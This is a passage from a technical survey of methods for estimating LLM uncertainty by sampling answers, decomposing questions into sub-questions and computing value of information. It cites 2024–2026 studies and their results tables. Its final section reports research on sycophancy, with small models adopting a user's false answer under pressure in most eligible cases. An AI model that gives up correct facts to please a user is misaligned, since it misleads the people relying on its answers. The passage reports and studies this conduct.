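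Such failures are common, according to Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*. They gave an entailment classifier 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." The average similarity score was only 0.29 out of 1. General-purpose software for comparing sentences makes the opposite mistake, giving an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs that differed only in the key fact, such as Paris in one answer and Madrid in the other.

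Hoche and colleagues trained a replacement on a model's own answers to factual questions. They trained it to score two correct answers to the same question as similar, and a correct and an incorrect answer as different. Across 18 combinations of model and dataset that they had not used in training, the replacement raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.610 to 0.726. The gain was much larger on trivia questions (0.577 to 0.840) than on one set of questions about images (0.637 to 0.666).

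A looser matching rule is another way to keep equivalent answers together. In *Clustered Self-Assessment*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026) group two answers if neither contradicts the other, which would put the year and the full date together. But the rule can hide disagreement when an answer is vague. If the first sample is "in the 1860s", then 1866 and 1869 both join its group because neither contradicts it.

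For sub-questions with short answers, the simplest solution is to ask for a fixed format, such as a four-digit year, and check whether the answers match exactly. Arana and colleagues found that plain answer entropy predicted errors as well as semantic entropy did on their tasks. They point out that the two are practically the same calculation when the answers are numbers or letters, so the result is little evidence of how they compare on open-ended questions.

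### Rewording the question and allowing reasoning

Sampling one prompt many times measures variation under one wording only. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, treat the input as a separate source of uncertainty, because a paraphrase can change the token probabilities even when the model and the decoding settings stay the same. To test for this, a tester writes several versions of the sub-question and takes the same number of samples from each. The entropy of the pooled answers then splits like the total in the formula for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, with wordings in place of versions of the model:

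H(answer) = average H(answer) within each wording + I(answer ; wording)

The last term measures how much the answer depends on the wording. Suppose "In what year did Dargomyzhsky die?" always produces 1869 and "What was the year of Dargomyzhsky's death?" always produces 1866. The answers to each wording have zero entropy, but the pooled answers have one bit, all of it due to the wording. A tester who used only one of the wordings would record no uncertainty.

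The new versions have to keep the original meaning. With only a few samples per wording, chance differences make the last term too large.

A tester also has to decide whether the model may reason before it answers. When it answers at once, the samples mostly show what it can recall. When it reasons first, it may work the answer out from other facts or talk itself out of a correct first guess, so the spread can go either way. Ou and colleagues tested 21 uncertainty measures on five models with and without written reasoning, and which measures worked best depended on this setting and on the task. A tester who wants to explain a conclusion that the model reached by reasoning should allow reasoning on the sub-questions too. (Resampling from the middle of the reasoning is a separate test.)

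### How well the spread predicts errors

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models and five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, web searches and school mathematics. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy over exact wordings scored 0.691, and a classifier trained on the models' hidden states scored 0.687. The probability that the model would say yes when asked whether its answer was true scored 0.698.

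The researchers also applied the method to the separate claims in a longer text, which is close to testing sub-questions. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 little-known people, and the researchers extracted 150 factual claims. Resampling the sentences did not work, because a new sentence might be about the person's family when the original was about their profession. Instead, for each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, GPT-4 answered every question three more times, and the researchers averaged the entropy over the questions. This picked out false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether a claim was likely to be true.

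Comparisons from 2026 still favour measures of agreement between samples, though others now beat semantic entropy. Deg and EigV performed best overall in tests by Ou and colleagues. Both keep a graded similarity for every pair of answers instead of sorting answers into strict groups, so a borderline pair affects the result less. With Hoche and colleagues' improved comparison, measures that use graded similarity also beat semantic entropy, with an average AUROC of about 0.76 against 0.726.

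Cao and colleagues turned the groups of answers into a multiple-choice question for the same model, added "None of the above", and used the probability the model assigned to the original answer's option as the measure of confidence. On trivia questions the AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.94 for all seven models, higher than for semantic entropy and the other measures they tried. With two extra samples, the method did as well as some of the other measures did with sixteen. Without the grouping step, the AUROC for one model fell from 0.940 to 0.874, because several options then meant the same thing and split the probability between them. The method needs token probabilities, which many providers withhold. It also measures confidence in only one answer, so the answer distribution is still needed to see which other answers the model might give.

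### Answering directly and through sub-questions

In a study that first appeared in February 2026, Madhwal and colleagues compared a model's direct answer to a question with the answer it reaches by working through the sub-questions. They reasoned that if the two answers differ, the direct one is probably unreliable.

Nine models answered the 1,433 questions with verified decompositions, which come from six datasets. One question asks which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital city. Its sub-questions ask for the founding members, then their capitals, then the northernmost of those. Each model answered every question in three ways, without access to documents or the web. In the direct version, the model received only the question. In the full-list version, it received all the sub-questions and answered them in one reply. In the one-at-a-time version, it answered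 each sub-question in a separate query, and a final query combined the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether answers were correct and whether they matched each other.

The table gives the averages over the six datasets, calculated from their results. The changes are in percentage points. The last column gives the share of questions on which the direct and full-list answers matched.

| Model | Direct accuracy (%) | Change with full list | Change one at a time | Agreement (%) |
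|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 21.8 | +10.1 | +5.5 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.9 | +9.9 | +7.2 | 20.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.9 | +10.7 | +14.1 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.3 | +11.9 | +9.3 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 32.1 | +11.0 | +12.1 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.2 | +11.5 | +11.4 | 42.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.9 | −2.9 | −3.3 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | +0.6 | −3.1 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.6 | +0.3 | −3.7 | 81.1 |

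Decomposition helped the six weaker models by about ten points but did not help the three strongest. Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the strongest models already carry out the intermediate steps when they answer directly. That is plausible especially for GPT-5.1, which ran at medium reasoning effort and so could work through the steps before giving its direct answer.

They call this a ceiling effect, but the strongest models still had plenty of room to improve. GPT-5.1 answered only 54% of the questions correctly on MuSiQue, the hardest dataset. The remaining errors seem to come mostly from missing facts, which a list of sub-questions cannot supply. When GPT-5.1's direct and full-list answers disagreed, both were wrong 67% of the time. The full list corrected the direct answer in 15% of these cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 18%.

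Disagreement between the direct answer and the full-list answer was more informative for the more accurate models. On Mintaka, one of the easier datasets, the reported figures imply that when the two answers conflicted, the direct answer was wrong 77% of the time for Mistral 7B, 73% for Llama 3.3 70B and 69% for GPT-5.1. The models' overall error rates were 59%, 38% and 14%, so a conflict raises the chance of an error about fivefold for GPT-5.1 but adds little information about Mistral, which is usually wrong anyway.

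Madhwal and colleagues present the trend with a ratio that makes it look steeper. They divide the number of correct direct answers that agree with the decomposed answer by the number of correct direct answers that don't. On Mintaka the ratio is 2 for Mistral and 42 for GPT-5.1. But GPT-5.1's direct and decomposed answers agreed on 94% of the Mintaka questions, so its ratio would be about 15 even if agreement were unrelated to correctness. The equivalent figure for Mistral is 0.7, so both models' ratios are roughly three times what they would be if the two were unrelated.

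### Using disagreement to withhold answers

The researchers turned this into a rule for replying "I don't know" when the direct and decomposed answers conflict. They scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of withheld answers that were wrong) with recall (the share of wrong answers that were withheld). Across three models and six datasets, the rule beat asking the model "Are you sure?" in 17 of 18 comparisons. With the full list, it raised GPT-5.1's F1 from 0.51 to 0.70 on HotpotQA and from 0.38 to 0.66 on MuSiQue. Most of the improvement came from catching more errors. On Bamboogle, a small set of two-step questions, recall for Llama 3.3 70B rose from 37% to 90%.

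F1 makes a rule look better than it is when the model is usually wrong. Qwen3-8B got 88% of the questions in the FRAMES dataset wrong, so withholding every answer would score 0.94, while the full-list rule scored 0.93. A rule cannot get a high AUROC by withholding every answer, and the full-list rule's AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.91. Its average AUROC over the six datasets did not rise steadily with model strength. It was about 0.75 for Qwen3-8B, 0.79 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.73 for GPT-5.1.

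The exception among the 18 comparisons was GPT-5.1 on CRAG, another set of factual questions, where "Are you sure?" scored 0.66 and disagreement scored 0.53. On these questions, the model often gave the same wrong answer by both routes. Withholding an answer whenever either test indicated doubt scored 0.75, so the two tests caught partly different errors.

Repeated sampling initially looked far worse than disagreement. The researchers sampled seven direct answers to each question and withheld the answer only if no single answer appeared at least four times, so a four-to-three split counted as certain. This rule caught 2% of the errors for Llama 3.3 70B on Bamboogle. A later version of the study used the number of matching samples as a score, and the best cut-off was six or seven out of seven. The table shows averages over three datasets.

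| Model | AUROC, repeated sampling | AUROC, disagreement | Recall, repeated sampling | Recall, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.55 |

With a sensible cut-off, repeated sampling comes close to the full-list rule for the two Qwen models and does better than it for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four. Llama is the only model for which repeated sampling is still far behind. Token use is similar, at 5.6 times that of a single direct answer for the full-list rule and 6.5 times for repeated sampling.

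### Whether disagreement shows uncertainty

Madhwal and colleagues conclude that disagreement between the two routes signals the model's internal uncertainty. They argue that a model answers consistently about facts it has learned, however the question is asked, but that its invented answers vary. Both answers were wrong in many cases, which fits this account. For example, when asked for the area of the most populous city in Punjab, GPT-5.1 gave 159 square kilometres directly and 1,772 through the sub-questions, while the reference answer was 310.

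The results for Llama 3.3 70B fit less well. Disagreement caught 88% of its errors and repeated sampling caught 55%, so at least a third of its wrong answers changed with the route but hardly varied between samples of the direct prompt. In the rewording formula, that variation is due to the wording. It may come from weak knowledge that one prompt is not enough to expose, or from the prompts themselves, since the full-list prompt included worked examples and the direct prompt did not. The researchers also collected only one answer by each decomposed route, mostly with greedy decoding, so they could not measure how much those answers would vary between samples.

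A model can also give conflicting answers when it can recall every fact involved. One question was how many more home runs the baseball player with the highest slugging percentage in 1954 hit than the first African American in the major leagues. Answering the sub-questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly named Willie Mays and Jackie Robinson, recalled 660 and 141 home runs, and subtracted to get 519, but its direct answer was 142. The model failed to combine facts it could recall, so a tester who took the disagreement as a sign of missing knowledge would have been wrong.

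Disagreement over the final answer also doesn't show which sub-question caused it. When asked directly, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly gave the birth date of the artist who painted the cover of *The Savage Frontier*. When it answered the sub-questions, it named Keith Parkinson instead of Larry Elmore as the artist, and so gave the wrong date. Asking it many times who painted the cover would show whether it alternates between the two names or always gives Parkinson.

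## Supplying the answer and measuring how the conclusion changes

The answer-supply test measures whether a model is split on a sub-question and whether that split affects its answers to the target question. Asking the sub-question many times shows only whether the model is split. In the answer-supply test, the tester puts one answer to the sub-question in the prompt, asks the target question and records how the model's answers change, then repeats this with each of the other answers the model tends to give to the sub-question.

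### The calculation

1. Sample the sub-question on its own, group the answers by meaning, and record the share of samples for each candidate answer.
2. Write one prompt per candidate. Each prompt states the candidate as a fact and then asks the target question, with all other wording the same.
3. Sample the target question under each prompt, in new conversations and at the same temperature.
4. Mix the resulting answer distributions, weighting each by its candidate's share in step 1.
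5. Take the entropy of the mixture and subtract the weighted average of the entropies under each candidate.

The result is the value of information:

VOI = H( Σₐ wₐ p(y | a) ) − Σₐ wₐ H( p(y | a) )

Here a is a candidate answer to the sub-question, wₐ is its share of the samples, and p(y | a) is the distribution of answers to the target question when the prompt supplies a.

Suppose the target question is whether a film's director was born in Spain. When a tester asks who directed the film, the model names director A in 60% of samples and director B in 40%. The tester then supplies each name in turn.

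| Director in the prompt | Weight | Share answering "born in Spain" | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.286 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.469 |
| Weighted mixture | – | 0.61 | 0.965 |

The mixture is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.61, which has an entropy of 0.965 bits. Once the prompt names a director, the average entropy is 0.6 × 0.286 + 0.4 × 0.469 = 0.359 bits. Naming the director therefore removes 0.605 of the 0.965 bits, allowing for rounding. The remaining 0.359 bits must come from another uncertainty, most likely about where the two directors were born.

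A model can be uncertain about a sub-question whose answer would not change its conclusion. Suppose it is also evenly divided between two release years for the film, which is one bit of entropy, but answers "born in Spain" 61% of the time whichever year the prompt gives. Knowing the year then has zero value.

The value is also zero if the model names director A every time, even though a prompt naming B would cut the share of "born in Spain" answers from 0.95 to 0.10. The conclusion depends heavily on the director, but the model is not in doubt about who the director is. If it named B in 1% of samples, the value would be only 0.03 bits. To measure how much a conclusion depends on a fact, whether or not the model doubts that fact, a tester should separately report the difference between the two shares (here 0.85).

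The value of information can't exceed the entropy of the sub-question's answers, so a tester can save queries by skipping sub-questions on which the samples all agree. This may skip a useful sub-question, because twenty unanimous samples can't rule out another answer that the model would give 14% of the time. If that answer were director B, knowing the director would be worth 0.34 bits. Small positive values, on the other hand, may be due to chance. With twenty samples for each of two candidates, chance differences add about 0.02 bits on average.

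It also helps to ask the target question with no answer supplied. If the model combines its sub-answers as the formula assumes, about 61% of its direct answers will be "born in Spain". If the share is 95% instead, its entropy is 0.286 bits. That is less than the 0.359 bits that remain after the prompt names a director, so using it in place of the mixture's entropy would make the value negative. Such a mismatch is incoherent, and it suggests that the model's direct answer doesn't weight the possible directors in the proportions found in the separate samples.

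### Why the true answer alone is not enough

A tester who saves effort by supplying only the correct answer from an answer key can mistake a confidently wrong model for an uncertain one, because both change their conclusions. Suppose director A is correct. When the prompt names A, a model split 60–40 between A and B moves from 0.61 to 0.95, while a model that always names B moves from 0.10 to 0.95. The second model changes more, even though it had no uncertainty about the director.

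CruxBench's forecasting test gave models the eventual answer to each crux. This shows how much the information helped, but not whether the forecaster had been unsure of the answer. Supplying every candidate answer, weighted by how often the model gives it, avoids this problem because the weights reflect the model's uncertainty.

Even with the full procedure, the conclusion can change or stay the same for several reasons. The table compares the direct answer with the answer under one supplied candidate.

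| Conclusion | Possible cause | What the samples show |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | The model was split on the sub-question | Several candidates when the tester asks the sub-question alone |
| Changed | The model was sure of a different answer | The same different answer every time |
| Changed | The model knew the answer but did not use it | The supplied answer every time, yet a different conclusion when asked directly |
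| Changed | The model went along with the prompt | Nothing that separates this suggestibility from real doubt |
| Changed | Chance | A shift that disappears with more samples |
| Did not change | The model already relied on this answer | The supplied answer every time, and a different conclusion under other candidates |
| Did not change | The sub-question does not affect the conclusion | The same conclusion under every candidate |
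| Did not change | The model disregarded the supplied answer | Replies that contradict the prompt or reach the conclusion another way |
| Did not change | A different gap hides the effect | A conclusion that varies widely under every candidate |
| Did not change | The fact matters only together with another | No effect until the prompt supplies both |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's wrong direct answer to the home-run question is an example of a model not using knowledge it has. Supplying the two totals might correct the answer even if the model was not uncertain about them.

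Supplying one answer at a time can miss facts that matter only in combination. Suppose a question asks whether the directors of two films come from the same country, and the model is evenly split between Spain and France for each. Supplying one director's country leaves the answer at 50–50, so each sub-question has a value of zero. Supplying both settles the question, so the pair has a value of one bit. When a conclusion varies a lot but no single sub-question has any value, the tester should supply answers in pairs.

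### Clarifying the question

The method began as a way to detect ambiguous questions. In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024) varied the prompt to try to separate ambiguity from missing knowledge without training several versions of a model. For their example question, "Who is the president of this country?", a model writes possible clarifications, such as that "this country" means the US. The model under test answers each clarified version several times, and the formula gives the entropy that clarification removes.

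The experiment used 200 questions from AmbigQA, whose annotators had marked which questions were ambiguous. GPT-4 wrote the clarifications, and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered each version ten times at a temperature of 0.5. AUROC measures how well a score ranks ambiguous questions above unambiguous ones. The entropy removed by clarification had an AUROC of 0.717. Semantic entropy scored 0.549 and asking the model how likely the question was to be ambiguous scored 0.550, both little better than guessing. Semantic entropy can be high either because the question is unclear or because the model doesn't know a fact, so it can't be used to separate the two cases.

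With the dataset's own human-written clarifications, the AUROC rose to 0.898. That figure is closer to an upper bound than a fair comparison, because annotators wrote alternative readings only for questions they had judged ambiguous. Still, the gap suggests that finding the right readings is the hard part. AmbigQA's ambiguities can be subtle, and some become apparent only after reading Wikipedia. The answer-supply test has the same weakness, since a candidate answer that never appears in the samples cannot affect the result.

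Refusals arise in any test that supplies answers. A clarification can be false or make no sense, and the model may then reply that it can't find any information. Hou and colleagues dropped a clarification if every answer to it was a refusal. If only some were, they spread the refusals' weight evenly over the other answers. This raises the entropy within that clarification, which their method counts as missing knowledge.

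*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on newer models, using GPT-4o to write the clarifications. The table gives the AUROC for detecting ambiguity in both studies. AmbigInst is a set of instructions that ChatGPT wrote to be obviously ambiguous, such as one to sort objects in ascending order, which could mean by size, weight or price.

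| Model answering | Test set | Semantic entropy | Clarification | Clarification with graded similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | AmbigQA | 0.549 | 0.717 | – |
| Phi-4 | AmbigQA | 0.533 | 0.635 | 0.692 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | AmbigQA | 0.461 | 0.595 | 0.604 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | AmbigInst | 0.660 | 0.813 | – |
| Phi-4 | AmbigInst | 0.606 | 0.717 | 0.864 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | AmbigInst | 0.559 | 0.697 | 0.860 |

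Clarification beat semantic entropy in every comparison, but the newer results on AmbigQA's realistic questions are weak. The studies used different clarifying models and probably different samples of questions, so the drop from the earlier results doesn't show that the method generally works worse on newer models.

The last column replaces ordinary entropy with one that accounts for partial similarity between answers. Walha and colleagues prove that the subtraction works for any measure of spread that is at least as high for a mixture as for its parts on average. To compute their own measure, they make a table of the similarity between every pair of sampled answers, divide it by the number of answers, and take the entropy of its eigenvalues, which add up to one and are more even when the answers differ more. If half the samples give one answer, half give another, and the similarity between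 the two is s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The entropy is one bit for unrelated answers (s = 0), 0.47 bits for nearly equivalent answers (s = 0.8), and zero for identical answers.

### Ambiguity or missing knowledge

The formula measures how much of the variation in the conclusion disappears once the sub-question has an answer. That variation counts as ambiguity if the sub-question is about what the user meant, which only the user can settle, and as missing knowledge if it concerns a fact about the world, which a reference work can supply.

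The question "In what year did the composer of *Rusalka* die?" is ambiguous because Dvořák and Dargomyzhsky each wrote an opera with that title. Suppose a model treats the two readings as equally likely. For Dvořák it always answers 1904. For Dargomyzhsky it answers 1869 in 60% of samples, 1866 in 30% and 1871 in 10%. The entropy of its answers across both readings is 1.65 bits. Telling the model which opera is meant reduces this by one bit on average, which is the part due to ambiguity. The remaining 0.65 bits come from the model's uncertainty about when Dargomyzhsky died. Its answers for him have an entropy of 1.30 bits, which is halved because that reading applies half the time.

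If the question specifies the *Rusalka* that premiered in Prague in 1901 and the model is still evenly split between the two composers, supplying the composer's name again removes one bit of uncertainty. That uncertainty is now due to missing knowledge, because the question has only one correct reading.

This is why Hou and colleagues reverse the labels used in the formula for different versions of a model. They count disagreement between clarifications as aleatoric, and count the remainder as epistemic only if ambiguity is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) cites earlier arguments that the labels depend on one's point of view. When a chatbot is deciding whether to ask a follow-up question, its uncertainty is irreducible at that moment but reducible if it asks. A tester can avoid the dispute by reporting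 the sub-question along with its value.

Hou and colleagues could use GPT-4 to generate readings of a question for another model because they wanted to know whether the question was ambiguous. To measure a particular model's lack of knowledge, however, a tester has to take both the candidates and their weights from that model. Otherwise the result would mix one model's uncertainty with another's reasoning.

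### Carrying answers through several steps

Many target questions depend on a chain of sub-questions, where the answer to one determines what the next is about. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Fu and Wu (2026) represented each target question as a graph, with an arrow from each sub-question to any other that directly needs its answer. They first checked whether models could write these graphs, then used correct graphs to calculate confidence in the final answer.

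The arrows in a graph determine which answers a tester must supply at each step. Liu and colleagues tested nine models on 2,417 MuSiQue questions, which take two to four steps and come with a reference decomposition. The models also received paragraphs containing the necessary facts, mixed with irrelevant paragraphs, so the main difficulty was finding and combining facts, not recalling them. In the easiest setting, the models saw all the steps and their answers and only had to draw the arrows. In the hardest, they had to write the whole graph.

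| Model | Graphs with every arrow correct, steps given | Steps recovered, whole graph | Arrows recovered, whole graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.6% | 96.0% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5 | 96.7% | 93.4% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.1% | 86.3% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77.8% | 80.0% | 61.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 68.8% | 34.4% |

In the easiest setting, Llama 3.1 70B's most common mistake was a shortcut, which appeared in 19% of its graphs. A shortcut usually links an early step straight to the final question and omits a link through the step between them. A tester following such a graph would supply the early answer where the later one belongs. When Llama wrote whole graphs, its main mistake was using too few steps. On four-step questions, it recovered 59% of the steps and 34% of the arrows, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered 92% and 81%.

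Some of these errors come from the test itself. The smallest model scored only 38.8% partly because it copied the example graph in the prompt. It got 79% of the graphs right when the example used neutral placeholders. A question can also have more than one valid graph, and the share of steps recovered depends on how closely a model's wording must match the reference. The ranking of the models changed little under different matching rules.

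To calculate confidence, Liu and colleagues sampled each step given the answers to the steps it depends on. They asked every starting sub-question ten times at a temperature of 0.7. For each later step, they took ten samples under every combination of earlier answers that had appeared. The prompt told the model to treat those answers as given even if the paragraphs suggested otherwise, and not to refuse. The probability of a final answer y is then

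p(y) = Σ Πᵢ p(aᵢ | answers to the steps that step i depends on)

The product runs over the steps, including the final one, and the sum runs over all combinations of intermediate answers that lead to y. With two steps, this is the weighted mixture from the director example, 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.61. Liu and colleagues used the probability of the most likely answer as its confidence score and did not subtract entropies, so their results test the mixture and not the value of information. A tester could calculate that value from the same samples.

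They compared this with sampling ten complete answers, each with written reasoning, and taking the share that agreed. The table shows each method's AUROC for telling correct answers from wrong ones and the share of questions it answered exactly right. 2WikiMultiHopQA is another set of multi-step questions.

| Model and questions | AUROC, whole answers | AUROC, step by step | Accuracy, whole answers | Accuracy, step by step |
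|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, MuSiQue | 0.766 | 0.795 | 57.2% | 56.8% |
| – two steps | 0.753 | 0.795 | 61.1% | 60.8% |
| – three steps | 0.770 | 0.816 | 54.7% | 59.2% |
| – four steps | 0.780 | 0.752 | 50.4% | 39.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.715 | 0.706 | 84.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, MuSiQue | 0.776 | 0.756 | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.723 | 0.611 | 82.1% | 82.7% |

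In the main result, for Llama on MuSiQue, step-by-step sampling scored 0.795 against 0.766 for sampling whole answers. The difference is statistically significant, but sampling whole answers did better in the other three combinations of model and dataset. Step-by-step sampling also needed an average of 41 samples per question, against ten for whole answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that the method works only when a model answers the individual steps well. Qwen was much better than Llama at drawing arrows but worse at answering the steps, which fits that explanation.

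The gain came from sampling each step under different answers to the earlier steps. Just showing Llama the graph in the prompt did not help, with an AUROC of 0.764.

The step-by-step method was less well calibrated on MuSiQue, with an expected calibration error of 0.206 against 0.161 for whole answers. It gave a wrong answer with confidence of at least 0.9 on 11% of all questions. Ten samples at a step can easily all agree by chance, which sets the leading answer's probability to 1. Liu and colleagues tried adding one imaginary sample for every answer that had appeared at the step under any condition. If all ten samples agree but the step has produced one other answer under another condition, the leading answer's probability becomes 11/12, or 0.917. This cut the calibration error to 0.147 and the share of confident wrong answers to 7%, while the AUROC barely moved, to 0.790. Most of the extra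 overconfidence therefore seems to come from using too few samples.

Four-step questions had a different problem. Accuracy fell from 50.4% when the model gave whole answers to 39.3% when it answered step by step. The fall in AUROC was not statistically significant, so working step by step mainly made the answers worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that a wrong answer at one step becomes a premise the model has to accept at the next. A model that writes out its whole reasoning can correct an earlier answer that doesn't lead to a solution.

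Incorrect arrows caused a similar loss. On 446 questions for which Llama had produced a usable but wrong graph, replacing the correct arrows with Llama's reduced the overlap between its answers and the reference answers from 0.657 to 0.599, and the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.738.

The step-by-step samples also help locate errors. Confidence at a single step separated right from wrong intermediate answers with an AUROC of 0.744. When the final answer was wrong, Liu and colleagues looked for the first wrong step that depended only on correct answers. That step had the lowest confidence in 70% of cases.

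The 70% is less impressive than it sounds because more than half of the questions have only two steps. Picking a step at random would succeed about 40% of the time if the final step counts as a candidate, and well over half the time if it doesn't. The AUROC for single steps is better evidence because it does not depend on how many candidates each question has.

### Assistants that calculate what to ask

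An assistant can ask its user for an answer instead of supplying one itself, but it first has to work out which answer would help. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant called REVOIR to do this by calculating the value of information.

When answering an ambiguous question, REVOIR writes five guesses about what the user wants and gives each a weight. It then drafts five clarifying questions. For each one, it simulates the reply a user would give under each guess, revises the weights, writes a new answer and scores how well that answer would serve the user. It asks the best question only if its expected score, minus a penalty for asking and replying, is higher than the score for answering immediately.

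REVOIR measures value by the quality of the final answer instead of by bits of entropy. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that the entropy version is a special case, in which the score is the logarithm of the probability that the assistant gives to the user's true meaning. The two versions can favour different actions. If a user asks when the composer of *Rusalka* died, finding out which of the two operas they mean is worth one bit in the entropy version. But an assistant that knows when each composer died could answer the user well by giving both dates, without asking which opera they mean.

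On ambiguous factual questions, with GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, two entropy-based methods asked between 1.3 and 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR for similar correctness. With the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, REVOIR's best correctness score was 0.553, after an average of 5.6 questions. An otherwise identical version that used entropy peaked at 0.540 and asked as many as nine questions without improving further. This difference in correctness is small even on the test's narrow scale, where answering immediately scored 0.495 and an assistant that had seen the correct answer scored 0.619. REVOIR's smaller number of questions is stronger evidence in its favor.

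The possibility of later corrections also affects the calculation. When users could correct a poor answer, REVOIR with Llama 3.1 8B asked fewer questions than the other methods and needed fewer clarifications overall, counting the corrections.

REVOIR weights each guess by a model's rating of how well it fits the conversation, so the weights are closer to stated confidence than to an answer distribution from repeated sampling. Matsnev also drops the simulation, because sampling at every step of a long task would be too slow and expensive. At each step, the agent states how incomplete the user's request seems, on a scale from 0 to 1, and asks for clarification if the number passes a threshold. Matsnev tested this on household tasks, half of which lacked necessary details. Averaged over five models, the F1 score for asking at the right times was 73% higher than for agents that stated only a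 general confidence. But a single number for the whole request does not show which missing detail would change the agent's next action.

Current models are poor at making that distinction unaided. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, gave four models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, and withheld facts that only a simulated person could provide. A solver calculated how much each fact mattered:

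regret = minₓ max( loss of plan x without the fact, loss of plan x with the fact )

The regret is the most the safest plan could lose while the agent doesn't know whether the fact holds. Unlike the value of information, it doesn't require probabilities, because it is a worst case. The regret is zero if one plan is best whether or not the fact holds.

In one task, using the true price of glucose syrup lowered a sweet manufacturer's best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but left the best recipe unchanged, so the regret was zero. The price would matter for a target question about how much profit to expect, but not for one about which recipe to use. In an answer-supply test, a tester can likewise change whether a supplied answer matters by changing only the target question.

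Tang and colleagues paired facts that changed the best plan with similar ones that did not. In a task about door-to-door rides, for example, one vehicle's early return time changed the plan but the other's did not. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the similar facts that did not. On the larger tasks, this small difference disappeared, and GPT-6.1 Sol learned only 37% of the facts that mattered despite asking roughly 11 questions per task. Across all 43 tasks, between 58% and 98% of the four models' first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 5–28% when the models had every fact from the start.

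A fact's importance also depended on what the agent already knew. In the ride-planning task, the first vehicle's return time had a regret of 0.353 when the agent knew only the written records, but 0.007 once it knew all the other facts. The regret for a 25-minute limit on each ride rose from zero to 0.141. An agent that ranked its questions once at the start would put the ride limit last, so the agent needs to recalculate the ranking after each answer.

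## Checking that the change comes from uncertainty and not from the prompt

When a tester supplies an answer in the prompt, a model may change its conclusion just because it follows the prompt. Models do this even with facts they otherwise get right, so a changed conclusion does not show that the model was uncertain beforehand. Weighting each candidate answer by how often the model gives it unprompted reduces this problem somewhat, but judging uncertainty by the size of the change alone does not.

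### How often models adopt a false answer

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, tested eight small open models on 1,500 factual questions. A question counted for a model only if the model answered both the original wording and a paraphrase correctly. A scripted user then argued for one particular false answer over up to four turns, first contradicting the model, then asserting the answer confidently, insisting on it and finally citing an authority. The table shows how often six of the models adopted the false answer, and how often they then gave the right one in a new conversation. (The other two models had fewer than 70 eligible questions each.)

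| Model | Eligible questions | Adopted the false answer | Then correct in a new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 97 | 89.7% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 241 | 82.6% | 97.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 287 | 55.4% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 97 | 95.9% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 313 | 95.8% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 174 | 51.7% | 91.1% |

The last column suggests that the pressure changed the models' replies but left them able to recall the facts, although the new prompt also told them to answer from their own knowledge. The models answered at temperature zero, so one that would give the right answer in only 60% of samples could still pass both checks. Some models may therefore have been uncertain about answers that passed, but it would take a lot of such uncertainty to explain adoption rates above 80%.

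How often a model adopts a false answer depends heavily on how hard the user pushes. When the user merely disagreed, Llama 3.2 3B adopted the false answer in 47 cases and Qwen 3.5 4B in three. Qwen 3.5 4B adopted false answers 27.3 percentage points more often when the user's arguments came one at a time than when they all came in the last turn. The model gave the same number of replies in both conditions, and filler text evened out the length.

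### The effect of wording and task

When a tester supplies an answer, some phrasings sway models more than others. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, wrote false versions of 3,462 facts in 19 ways each. They analysed 16 models of up to about 30 billion parameters, using only facts that each model got right without the false statement. They counted a model as persuaded only if it accepted the false answer and rejected the true one.

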